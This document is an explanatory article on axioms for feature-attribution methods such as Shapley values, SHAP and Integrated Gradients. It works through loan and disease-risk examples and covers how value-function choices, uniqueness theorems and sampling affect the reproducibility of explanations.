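# Desirable axioms for explanation methods: reproducibility, consistency across models and correlated inputs

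## What is a feature attribution, and what can be asked of it?

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input of a predictive model, describing how much each input contributed to the model's prediction. A model here is any rule, usually one that a computer has fitted to past data, that takes some variables, called inputs (or often "features"), and returns a number, called the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as a function f that takes d inputs x = (x1, ..., xd) and returns a prediction f(x). They describe an attribution method as one that returns d numbers dividing the credit or blame for f(x) among the inputs.

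People want such scores because many of the most accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, contain no rule that a person could read. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, introduce the problem with the example of a bank, where the scores measure how much each input influenced the decision on one applicant. Most of what follows uses a small version of this example.

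### A loan model with age in it twice

A bank scores loan applicants, and a higher score means a better chance of getting the loan. The bank has three inputs for each applicant. X1 is age. X2 is the same age computed from the birthdate, so X1 = X2 for every applicant in the data. X3 is income, which is independent of age in this population. All three are standardised, so 0 is the population average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

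The bank's model, model A, is

f = 2·X1 + X3

and X2 does not appear in it. An applicant with x = (1, 1, 1) gets a prediction of 3. The average prediction over all applicants is 0, so there are 3 points to account for. Income presumably accounts for 1 of them. The other 2 come from age, and the difficulty is whether they belong to X1 alone, because only X1 is in the formula, or to X1 and X2 together, because nothing in the data could ever tell the two apart.

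### One prediction or many, the model or the data

A local attribution gives each input a score for a single prediction. A global attribution gives each input one score for the whole model or a dataset. The usual way to get global scores is to combine local scores from many cases, as Robnik-Šikonja (2018) does in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* to explain whole models.

A plain average of local scores can make a feature that matters look irrelevant. Suppose the local score of X1 under model A is 2·x1, as it is for one method below. Age is standardised, so these scores average to 0 over the population, and age would appear not to matter. Robnik-Šikonja avoids this by collecting the evidence for and against an outcome separately. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, average the magnitudes of the scores instead. If age and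 income both follow a normal distribution, that gives about 1.6 for X1 and 0.8 for X3, which is the two-to-one ratio we would hope for.

A separate distinction is whether the scores are supposed to explain the model or the world. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) contrasts the engineer, who wants to know how a model works in order to debug it, with the scientist, who uses the model to learn about the world. The two can need different answers. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, a model may use only one column, although both are equally informative about the world. Harel and colleagues sorted existing methods by both distinctions and found none that explained a single case from the data without using a model. Such a method would have to identify which of a patient's characteristics was responsible for his stroke,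 and individual causal effects like this are notoriously hard to estimate.

"Explaining the data" is itself several things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate them by spelling out what it would mean for an input to be irrelevant. Take X2 in the loan example, and suppose that repayment really does depend on age and income:

- As far as the function f goes, X2 is irrelevant, since changing X2 alone never changes the prediction.
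- As far as association goes, X2 is relevant, since it varies with repayment.
- Given the other inputs, X2 adds no information about repayment and so is irrelevant. But the same is true of X1, and a test of this kind would dismiss both age columns although age matters.
- For predictive accuracy the result is similar: the bank could drop either column, refit the model and lose nothing.
- Whether changing an applicant's age would change repayment is a causal question, which the formula for f cannot settle.

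Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not swap methods or benchmark them against each other unless they know the methods target the same notion of irrelevance. That seems right, and a good deal of published disagreement about attributions may well come from ignoring it.

### What a set of inputs is worth

Many attribution methods first assign a value to every set of inputs, then derive a score for each input from those values. The rule that assigns the values is called the value function, and v(S) is the value of the set S when the other inputs are treated as unknown.

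A model cannot run with inputs missing. Model A needs numbers for both X1 and X3, so somebody has to decide what to fill in. There are two common choices.

The marginal value function draws the unknown inputs from the population without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's own values on the inputs in S, X_rest for the randomly drawn values of the others, and E for the average over those draws. The literature also calls this version interventional. The conditional value function, also called observational, draws the unknown inputs only from people who match the applicant on the known ones:

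v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose that we know only the applicant's birthdate, so that S = {X2}. In the marginal version X1 and X3 come from the population at large, both average 0, and v(S) = 0. In the conditional version we look only at people whose birthdate gives a standardised age of 1. All of them have X1 = 1 as well, so v(S) = 2. For all eight sets the values are:

| Known inputs S | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
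|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 2 | 2 |
| X2 | 0 | 2 |
| X3 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X2 | 2 | 2 |
| X1, X3 | 3 | 3 |
| X2, X3 | 1 | 3 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 3 | 3 |

The columns differ in the two rows where the birthdate is known and X1 is not. They would be identical if the inputs were independent. Sarpong and Commey also list the simpler option of filling the gaps with the values of one fixed reference case. With the average applicant (0, 0, 0) as the reference, this gives the same values as the marginal column for model A, but the two methods can give different values for a nonlinear model.

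### From values to scores: the Shapley formula

An obvious way to score an input is to remove it from the full set and see how far v falls. In the conditional column, this gives X1 a score of 3 − 3 = 0. X2 also gets 0 and X3 gets 1, so the scores add up to only 1 of the 3 points. Robnik-Šikonja describes this weakness in methods that hide one input at a time, where hiding just one of two inputs changes nothing if either would do. Scoring each input by what it is worth alone makes the total too high, with 2, 2 and 1 adding up to 5.

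The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a group of cooperating players, is an average over everything in between. Put the n inputs in some order and add them one at a time. Each input gets the amount by which v changes when it arrives. Then average over all n! orders. An equivalent formula runs over sets instead of orders:

φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

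The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before input i.

With the marginal value function, X1 in model A adds 2 wherever it comes in the order, X2 adds 0 and X3 adds 1, so every order gives the same result and the attribution is (2, 0, 1). Chen and colleagues give a shortcut for any linear model, in which an input with coefficient β, value x and population mean μ scores β(x − μ).

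With the conditional value function, whichever of X1 and X2 is added first provides all the information about age and contributes 2, and the other contributes 0. X1 comes before X2 in three of the six orders, so each averages 1. X3 always adds 1, so the attribution is (1, 1, 1). The formula over sets gives the same result. For X2, the empty set has weight 1/3 and a gain of 2, the set {X3} has weight 1/6 and a gain of 2, and the two sets containing X1 have a gain of 0, so the total is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.

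So the same model and applicant have two attributions, each made up of Shapley values that add up to 3. The axioms that single out the Shapley formula do not determine which is right, because they take v as given.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree when inputs are correlated but not exact copies. Chen and colleagues study the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs are independent, both value functions give (1, 2, 3). If x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, working through the orders gives conditional scores of 2 + ρ/2 for x2 and 3 − ρ/2 for x3. These scores get closer as ρ rises, and both equal 2.5 when one input is a copy of the other. The marginal scores stay at 2 and 3 whatever the correlation.

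### Choosing between the two value functions

Each choice has a drawback. The marginal version runs the model on cases that cannot exist. To find the worth of {X1}, it keeps X1 at 1 and draws X2 at random, which might produce an applicant who is older than average by one column and younger than average by the other. This is harmless for model A, since X2 is not in the formula. But a more complicated model that used both columns could return almost anything for such a person, and the scores would depend on that output. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that attributions can mislead for this reason when inputs are highly correlated. But it also reports that the analysts in its study found an even cruder variant the clearest. That variant draws every unknown input separately, so it breaks even more of the connections between inputs.

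The conditional version gives credit to inputs that the model does not use, as it did with X2. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index still received a conditional score because it correlates with the inputs in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider crediting unused inputs a drawback of the conditional approach. Chen and colleagues suggest it could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive input that its makers excluded, though they grant that a plain correlation analysis can also find stand-ins.

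Conditional values are also hard to compute because they require the distribution of the unknown inputs for every possible set of known ones. Estimating this by counting matches in the data can fail badly. For an applicant with x = (1, 1, 4), model A predicts 6 and the conditional attribution should be (1, 1, 4). But if nobody else in the data has exactly this age or exactly this income, then knowing any single input leaves the applicant as the only match. Every non-empty set is then worth 6, and each input gets 2. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the general form of this failure. On records of 442 diabetes patients, they tried counting near matches instead and found that the attributions changed with how near a match had to be, with no clear rule for choosing that threshold.

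Perhaps partly for this reason, common software tends to use the marginal version instead. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it is the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program that computes Shapley values for models built from decision trees. Users who don't know about the choice therefore get the marginal version.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two kinds of score should depend on the purpose. In one of their two experiments, they fitted a model of loan default to data from the lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of score, and replaced up to ten inputs with their average values in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was partly to be expected, because the log odds in their model are linear, and an input's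 marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change that comes from setting it to its average. But the practical point still holds, since a refused applicant gains nothing by changing an input that the bank's model does not use.

In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes at every point in the ranking, because they assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped. Some of that advantage was due to the choice of the lasso. When they fitted an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs, the marginal scores reflected that spread.

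### Axioms, and four demands on a method

Real datasets don't come with correct attributions, so researchers cannot check a method's scores against the truth. They can instead state in advance how the scores should behave. In this literature, an axiom is a requirement of this kind that a method must meet for every model and every case. One axiom is that an input with no effect on a model must score zero, so X2, which has no effect on model A, must score zero there. The marginal Shapley value meets this axiom, but the loan example is enough to show that the conditional Shapley value does not.

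Sarpong and Commey like axioms because a proof that a method satisfies one holds for any dataset. They think that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But a method can satisfy an axiom that does not suit the purpose. In the gene experiment, for example, it was wrong to give zero attribution to every feature outside the fitted model.

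Four demands are common. Reproducibility requires that running a method again on the same model and the same applicant give the same scores. This is easy with eight sets to evaluate, but the number of sets doubles with every input and passes a billion at thirty, so programs often sample the orders at random, and two runs may draw different samples. Cross-model consistency requires that models which make the same predictions on real data get the same attributions. A competing bank could take the age from the birthdate instead and give every applicant the same result as the first bank, and it is unclear whether its explanations should match too.

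People also expect the inputs that matter most to get high scores, which requires defining what it means for an input to matter. And they expect a method to sensibly treat inputs that carry the same information, such as age and birthdate. That could mean splitting the credit between them, giving both full credit, or crediting whichever the model uses.

Lists of desirable properties existed by 2018. Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* takes one from *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, 2018) and presents it in the chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. Four of the properties describe explanation methods, such as how much computation they need and how many kinds of model they can handle. The other nine describe individual explanations: accuracy, fidelity to the model, consistency, stability, comprehensibility,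 certainty, degree of importance, novelty and representativeness.

The entries in Molnar's list are informal, and Molnar says it is not clear how to measure all of them. "Consistency" means that models trained on the same task get similar explanations if they make similar predictions. Molnar finds this tricky because two such models may use different inputs, in which case their explanations should differ. "Stability" mainly means that similar cases get similar explanations, but Molnar also includes variation from random sampling under it, so reproducibility has no entry of its own. "Degree of importance" is whether an explanation shows which of its parts mattered most. The list has no entry for redundant inputs.

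## Which axioms single out a method, and what do they leave open?

Averaging over all orders is one of many rules that could divide the 3 points in the loan example. The usual argument for the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley listed a few conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only his formula meets them all. People who explain models with Shapley values often cite this theorem or a later variant.

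### The four Shapley axioms

Let N be the set of all inputs, and let φ be a rule that turns any value function v into a score φ_i(v) for each input i. The axioms are:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v).
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S, then φ_i(v) = 0.
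- Additivity: φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w) for any two value functions v and w.

To see why only one rule satisfies all four, measure v from the average prediction, so that v(∅) = 0, and break it into pieces, one for each non-empty set T. The piece c_T is whatever T is worth beyond the pieces of the smaller sets inside it:

c_T = v(T) − Σ c_R, over all non-empty R strictly inside T

Now take a value function with a single piece, which pays c_T once every input in T is known and nothing before that. Inputs outside T never add anything, so the dummy axiom gives them 0. Inputs inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores total c_T. Each must get c_T / |T|. Since any v is the sum of its pieces, additivity then settles the scores for v too:

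φ_i(v) = Σ c_T / |T|, over all T that contain i

The Shapley formula satisfies the four axioms, so this must be the Shapley value in another form. In the conditional version of the loan example, the pieces are 2 for {X1}, 2 for {X2}, 1 for {X3}, −2 for {X1, X2} and 0 for the rest. The piece for {X1, X2} is −2 because the two age columns together are worth 2, not 4. X1 gets 2 plus half of −2, which is 1, as before.

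The proof needs all four axioms. Doubling all Shapley values breaks only efficiency. Adding the inputs in one fixed order, with no averaging, breaks only symmetry. Splitting the total equally among all inputs breaks only the dummy axiom, and splitting it equally among the inputs that are not dummies breaks only additivity. Additivity is perhaps the hardest axiom to defend as a matter of fairness. It is easier to defend for models, since many models are sums of smaller ones and it is convenient if their explanations add up too. Critics of efficiency object mainly that copies of an input have to share a fixed total.

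### Monotonicity, or what the SHAP papers call consistency

In 1985 the game theorist H. Peyton Young replaced additivity and the dummy axiom with monotonicity, which compares two value functions v and w. If input i adds at least as much in w as in v, whichever other inputs are already known, then φ_i(w) must be at least φ_i(v). Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity.

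The proof is by induction on the number of pieces c_T. With no pieces, symmetry and efficiency make every score 0. Suppose the theorem holds for value functions with fewer pieces than v. If input i is missing from the set of at least one piece, deleting that piece leaves i's contributions unchanged, so monotonicity, applied in both directions, keeps its score the same. That score is already determined because the new value function has fewer pieces. The remaining inputs belong to every piece, so they are interchangeable and split the rest of the total equally.

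Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this result into machine learning with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They require three properties. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness gives a score of 0 to any input that is absent from the case, so it adds no constraint when every applicant has filled in every field. Consistency is Young's monotonicity applied to the value functions of two models at the same case.

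"Consistency" is a misleading name for monotonicity, which doesn't require similar models to get similar explanations. Molnar uses the word for that requirement. The competing bank reads age from the birthdate and has the model 2·X2 + X3. With the marginal value function, X1 adds 2 to every set at the first bank and 0 to every set at the second. Its score therefore falls from 2 to 0, which satisfies monotonicity even though the two banks give every applicant the same result.

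Lundberg and Lee were also wrong to claim that symmetry was redundant and that their three properties were enough to single out the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample with the model x1·x2·x3, where each input is 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise 0. A method that adds the inputs in a fixed order has all three properties. When all three inputs are 1, it gives almost all the credit to the last one added, whereas the Shapley value gives each input about 1/3.

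In a University of Amsterdam bachelor thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, Van Batenburg (2025) goes through the theorem in more detail and gives a smaller counterexample, in which two inputs are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. A fixed order gives them 2 and 1, while symmetry requires 1.5 each. He also found that the formula printed with the theorem attaches the weights to the wrong sets. With one of three inputs missing, it gives scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which add up to 1 instead of 2. His corrected theorem restores symmetry and applies it, along with monotonicity, only to the inputs that are present. None of this changes what the software computes in practice, but anyone who accepts SHAP because of its axioms is also accepting symmetry.

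### Fever and cough

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) use two models of a patient's disease risk to show that a familiar method can violate monotonicity. Model 1 returns 80 if the patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Model 2 is the same except that a cough adds 10, so it returns 90 for both symptoms, 10 for cough alone and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

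Both models are decision trees, which sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. A common score for each input to a tree is its gain, the reduction in squared error from the questions about that input. In Model 1, the first question is about fever. The outputs have a variance of 1,200, and the fever question removes 400 of that by separating patients into groups averaging 0 and 40. A second question, about cough in the patients with fever, removes the other 800.

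In model 2 the variance is 1,425. Cough is now the better first question, because it removes 625 while fever would remove only 400. Fever comes second and removes the remaining 800. So the gain for cough falls from 800 to 625, although the models differ only in that the second relies more on cough.

To compute the Shapley values, take a patient with both fever and cough. Model 1 has an average output of 20. Knowing about either symptom alone raises the expected output to 40, and knowing about both raises it to 80. Each symptom adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 30. In model 2, the average output is 25, and the expected output is 45 with fever alone known, 50 with cough alone known, and 90 with both known. Fever still adds 20 or 40, so its Shapley value is still 30. Cough now adds 25 or 45, so its value rises to 35.

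Working out the other measures that Lundberg and colleagues discuss gives the following:

| Measure | Fever, model 1 | Cough, model 1 | Fever, model 2 | Cough, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Saabas score, patient with both | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Error after shuffling the input | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Shapley value, patient with both | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
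| Average size of Shapley value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

The Saabas method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each input with the change in expected output when the tree splits on it. This is a Shapley calculation that uses only one order, the order of the tree's splits. Gain has the same defect. Both methods credit the symptom that comes later in the tree with the joint effect of the two symptoms, so if model 2 had split on fever first, the gain for cough would have risen to 1,025.

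This is a good reason not to compare gain between models, or even between two inputs of one model. It is a weaker reason to prefer the Shapley value in particular, because shuffling an input's values also gives cough appropriate credit, as Lundberg and colleagues point out.

They also showed 34 people recruited online the tree for model 1 and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. An equal split was the most popular answer. But model 1 treats the two symptoms identically, so the survey is evidence that people like symmetry, but it doesn't test monotonicity.

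### Integrated Gradients

The Shapley value switches inputs from unknown to known in a single step. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for neural networks, changes them all gradually instead. It needs a baseline x', which is a reference case such as the average applicant. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case x, takes the slope of the model in input i at every point on the way, and multiplies the average slope by the distance that input i has moved:

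IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + t(x − x')) dt, for t from 0 to 1

The first bank's model has slopes of 2, 0 and 1 everywhere, so an applicant at (1, 1, 1) gets scores of (2, 0, 1) from the average baseline. The method requires slopes, and decision trees have no useful ones, so it could not score the fever model.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, start from four axioms that integrated gradients satisfies. Three are familiar: efficiency (which they call completeness), the dummy axiom, and linearity, which is additivity plus the rule that scaling a model's output scales its attributions by the same factor. The fourth is implementation invariance, which requires that two models computing the same function get the same attributions. But every method that integrates slopes along some path from baseline to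 case also satisfies these four, as does any average of such methods. When baseline values replace the unknown inputs, the Shapley value is one such average, taken over the n! paths that change one input at a time.

The original paper claimed that symmetry then picks out the straight line. In 2021 Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples. Symmetry for a path method only bites when two inputs start at the same value and end at the same value, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all the others. Lundstrom and colleagues found faults in another part of the argument in 2022. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the claim with four different sets of axioms:

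| Candidates | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods using one path that never turns back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, efficiency, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline, smooth models | Linearity, efficiency, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, smooth models | A rule for monomials, continuity under Taylor approximation |

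Affine scale invariance means that switching a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not change its score. Non-decreasing positivity rules out negative scores when no move from the baseline towards the case lowers the prediction. Both are easy to accept. The axioms that do most to single out a method are more specific. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the inputs' values when the baseline is 0 and the model depends only on the sum of its inputs. This makes sense when several people put money into one fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a model, and it is hard to see why anyone would want it for the sum of an age and an income.

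Symmetric monotonicity extends Young's idea to slopes. If one model is never steeper in input i than another model is in input j, then i must not get more credit per unit of change than j. The extension to networks with kinks requires either a version of this axiom without slopes or the addition of non-decreasing positivity.

For the monomial x1 to the power 100, times x2, with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101, because x1 appears 100 times in the product. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the product is 0 if either is missing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but which split is right seems to depend on the question, since setting either input to 0 has the same effect.

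Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on (x1 + x2)³ at the point (5, 1), where the output to divide is 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, the 5 to 1 ratio that proportionality requires. The Shapley value with baseline 0, which they call Baseline Shapley, gives 170 and 46. They also give a uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley. Its axioms include linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance, but demand monotonicity replaces proportionality. Demand monotonicity means that if a model's output never falls as an input rises, then raising that input in a given case must not lower the input's score. Their proof carries over results from cost-sharing theory, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that the companion proof for Integrated Gradients drew criticism for doing this. The theorem for Baseline Shapley may need similar repairs.

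If both theorems hold, no method can satisfy all the axioms on both lists, because it would have to give both 180 and 170. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, and suggest using the less common axioms to decide which method suits which purpose.

### One theorem, many Shapley values

Shapley's axioms leave the choice of value function open, as the loan example showed. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a range of published methods that use the Shapley formula but give different results. Some refit the model on every subset of the inputs, some average over the conditional distribution, some treat the inputs as independent, and some replace missing inputs with baseline values. The uniqueness theorem can be used to justify each of them, so Sundararajan and Najmi consider it meaningless as a reason to choose any one.

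The choice can even change the total to be explained. Suppose two inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. At (1, 1) the prediction is 1. The average prediction over real cases is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to explain. If the two inputs are instead drawn independently, the average prediction is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to explain, and efficiency holds in both cases.

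A related problem is that Shapley's axioms apply to v, while the person reading the scores cares about f. In the loan example, X2 gets a conditional score of 1 without violating the dummy axiom, because knowing the birthdate changes v. Sundararajan and Najmi found that demand monotonicity fails in the same way. Their model is 100·x1 + x2, and the data consist of three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (1, 0), the conditional score of x2 is about 16. Raising x2 to 1 raises the prediction but lowers x2's score to about −8. This happens because x2 = 0 occurs only alongside x1 = 1, so knowing that x2 is 0 implies that x1 is 1.

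They report that linearity also fails, but this depends on which inputs are scored. In their example, input y scores 22.5 for the model y², 0 for the model x, and 13.25 for the sum of the two. They get the first two figures by scoring only the input that each model uses. If both inputs are scored for both models, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25.

Their remedy is to state the axioms for f directly, which leads them to Baseline Shapley. This method always gives unused inputs 0, but someone still has to choose the baseline. Suppose our applicant at (1, 1, 1) is refused. Against the average applicant, the scores are (2, 0, 1), none of them negative, so they do little to explain the refusal. Against a successful applicant of the same age with an income of 2, the scores are (0, 0, −1), and the applicant learns that income made the difference. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend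 a baseline like this, which matches the applicant on whatever the applicant cannot change. They consider the freedom to choose a baseline an advantage, though they grant that some problems have no obvious one. For those, they suggest averaging over many baselines drawn from the data, which brings back the marginal value function.

### Are the axioms too strict?

The complaint so far has been that the axioms leave too much open. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, make the opposite complaint. They show that efficiency and the dummy axiom alone already dictate the scores of any model that uses a single input, which must receive the entire change from the baseline. With linearity added, the scores of any smooth model take the form

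φ(x, f) = ∇f(x0) · (x − x') + φ(x, R)

where the product is taken input by input, x0 is any point one likes, and R is what remains of f after a straight-line approximation at x0. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the second term is at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of inputs, M is the greatest curvature of the model, and L limits how much the scores can move when the predictions move a little. So for a nearly linear model, every method with these axioms gives roughly slope times distance. That simple method has known faults, such as a tendency to pick out edges in images, and the others may inherit them.

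The result is correct but probably less damaging than it sounds. Most people would want agreement on nearly linear models, and on a curved model like the cube above, the axioms permit both 180 and 170. A network with kinks must be smoothed first, and M grows as the smoothed version gets closer to the original, so the bound is of little use.

The bound also does not cover Integrated Gradients. As n grows, the predictions of the model sin(n(x1 − x2))/n shrink towards 0 everywhere. But at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients still gives scores of 1 and −1, so no finite L satisfies the bound.

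Taimeskhanov and Garreau also argue that adjusting the axioms makes them contradict each other. Efficiency without a baseline is impossible, since a model that always outputs 5 has only dummy inputs, which must score 0, yet their scores would have to total 5. A local dummy axiom, which gives 0 to an input that makes no difference near the case, conflicts with efficiency when a model jumps from 0 to 1 at a distant threshold. The model is flat around the case, so all scores are 0, but efficiency requires them to add up to 1. This second conflict matters more in practice, because it is natural to call an input unimportant if it would have made no difference in the case at hand.

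Their alternative keeps only linearity and a continuity condition, which requires the scores to converge whenever the predictions do. (The sine example shows that Integrated Gradients fails this condition too.) They start with a model that returns 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two inputs, if x1 lies within the box's range, they give it a score equal to the box's width along x2. They reason that a box covering nearly the whole range of x2 barely restricts x2, so x1 should get the credit. Any continuous model is approximately a sum of these box models, using small boxes and multiplying each by the continuous model's value there. Adding up their scores and letting the boxes shrink gives x1 a score equal to the average prediction with x1 held at its actual value and x2 spread evenly over its range.

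In general, the score of input j is a weighted average of f over all possible cases. The user sets the weights, which may be negative, by deciding how to score a box. Some weights reproduce existing methods: weighting by the people who match the applicant on input j gives the conditional v({j}), and drawing the other inputs from the population gives the marginal v({j}). These are the scores each input gets on its own, before any Shapley averaging, so efficiency fails, as it did in the loan example. The dummy axiom also fails. If model 1 in the fever example ignored a third symptom, that symptom would score 20, the average output.

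Giving up efficiency and the dummy axiom therefore has a real drawback, and the user now has to choose weights instead of a value function or a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest choosing the weights that do best on some measure of quality. They work this out for linear models whose important inputs are already known, using recall, the share of those inputs that score above a threshold. A method can get full recall by giving every input a high score, so recall would need to be combined with a penalty for false positives. A way to find good weights for models whose important inputs are unknown would also help, since those are the models people want explained.

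## Does a method give the same answer when it is run again?

The uniqueness theorems apply to exact scores, but many programs estimate the scores from a random sample. A bank could therefore explain the same refusal twice and give the applicant two different main reasons. Retraining the model can also change the scores, but then the scores explain a different model.

### What can change between runs

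Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for models of any kind, draws random sets of inputs, computes their values, and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, generates random cases around the one it is explaining, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to the closer cases. It uses the coefficients of that linear model as scores, rather than Shapley values.

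| Method | Random part | Choices that also affect the scores |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Cases generated around the applicant | Number of cases, how far around to look |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | Orders | Background sample or baseline |
| Kernel SHAP | Sets of inputs | Background sample or baseline |
| Exact TreeSHAP | None | Background sample, in the marginal version |
| Integrated Gradients | None | Baseline, number of steps along the path |

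Exact TreeSHAP and Integrated Gradients give the same scores on every run once the user has fixed the choices in the last column. The background sample, the set of cases that supplies values for the unknown inputs, can affect the scores considerably. Suppose the bank draws 40 past applicants at random. Their mean standardised age will typically differ from 0 by about 1/√40, or 0.16. The marginal score of X1 is 2·(x1 − mean), so it will vary by about 0.32 around its proper value of 2, even if the program evaluates every set exactly.

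If the bank saves those 40 applicants and reuses them, its scores will repeat, but they will still depend on who happened to be in the sample. Fixing the seed of the random number generator also makes the output repeat, but with the same error each time.

### How many samples are enough?

A Shapley value estimated from m random orders is the average of m contributions. If these contributions have standard deviation σ, the estimate has a standard error of σ/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

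In the loan example with the marginal value function, X1 adds 2 in every order, so a single order gives the right answer. With the conditional value function, X1 adds 2 if it comes before X2 and 0 if it comes after, so σ is 1. An estimate from 100 orders will be about 1, with a standard error of 0.1.

Ranking two inputs correctly can take many more orders than estimating their scores roughly. Suppose the true scores of two inputs differ by 0.05, and the difference between their contributions has a standard deviation of 0.5 from one order to the next. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.05, the same size as the gap, and the estimated difference has the wrong sign in about 16% of runs. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens about 27% of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84). To reduce the share of runs with the wrong sign to 2.5%, the gap must be 1.96 standard errors,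 which takes about 384 orders, or (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)².

The ranking of tied inputs can change between runs however many orders are used. In the conditional version, X1 and X2 both have a true score of 1, but with an odd number of orders, one of them must come first more often and so rank higher. In half of all reruns, the other ranks higher.

### How much do real explanations vary?

For a model with few inputs, the variation between runs can be small. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then explained its predictions for 120 people several times. The input rankings from two runs had a median correlation of 0.997 with Kernel SHAP and 0.944 with LIME, and the top three inputs were typically the same. Age's share of the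 total score typically changed by 0.0009 with Kernel SHAP and 0.0044 with LIME.

This was an easy case for Kernel SHAP, because twelve inputs have only 4,096 subsets and the program used 1,500 samples. LIME also ran the model only 5,000 times per explanation, against about 60,000 for Kernel SHAP, so the factor of five is weak evidence of how the methods would compare with equal numbers of runs.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, found rankings to be less stable. They explained neural networks trained on five datasets, including one of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 inputs each. Allowing a 5% chance of error, they could not confirm even the top input for more than a quarter of the applicants they tried. In the unconfirmed cases, the top input's lead was too small for the number of samples, though it may still have been the right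 one.

### Testing a ranking

Their test builds on the calculation above. If the program draws separate random sets for each input, the variances of the two inputs' contributions add up, and the number of samples needed for each is

m = (1.96 / gap)² · (σ_i² + σ_j²)

With a gap of 0.05 and variances that sum to 0.25, this again gives 384 samples. Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% error rate instead of 2.5%, because the user picks the leading input after seeing the scores, and either input could have led by luck. The formula gives a bare minimum. With 384 samples, the ranking is right in 97.5% of runs, but the estimated gap is too small to pass the test in about half of all runs. Confirming the ranking with 90% probability would take about 1,050 samples.

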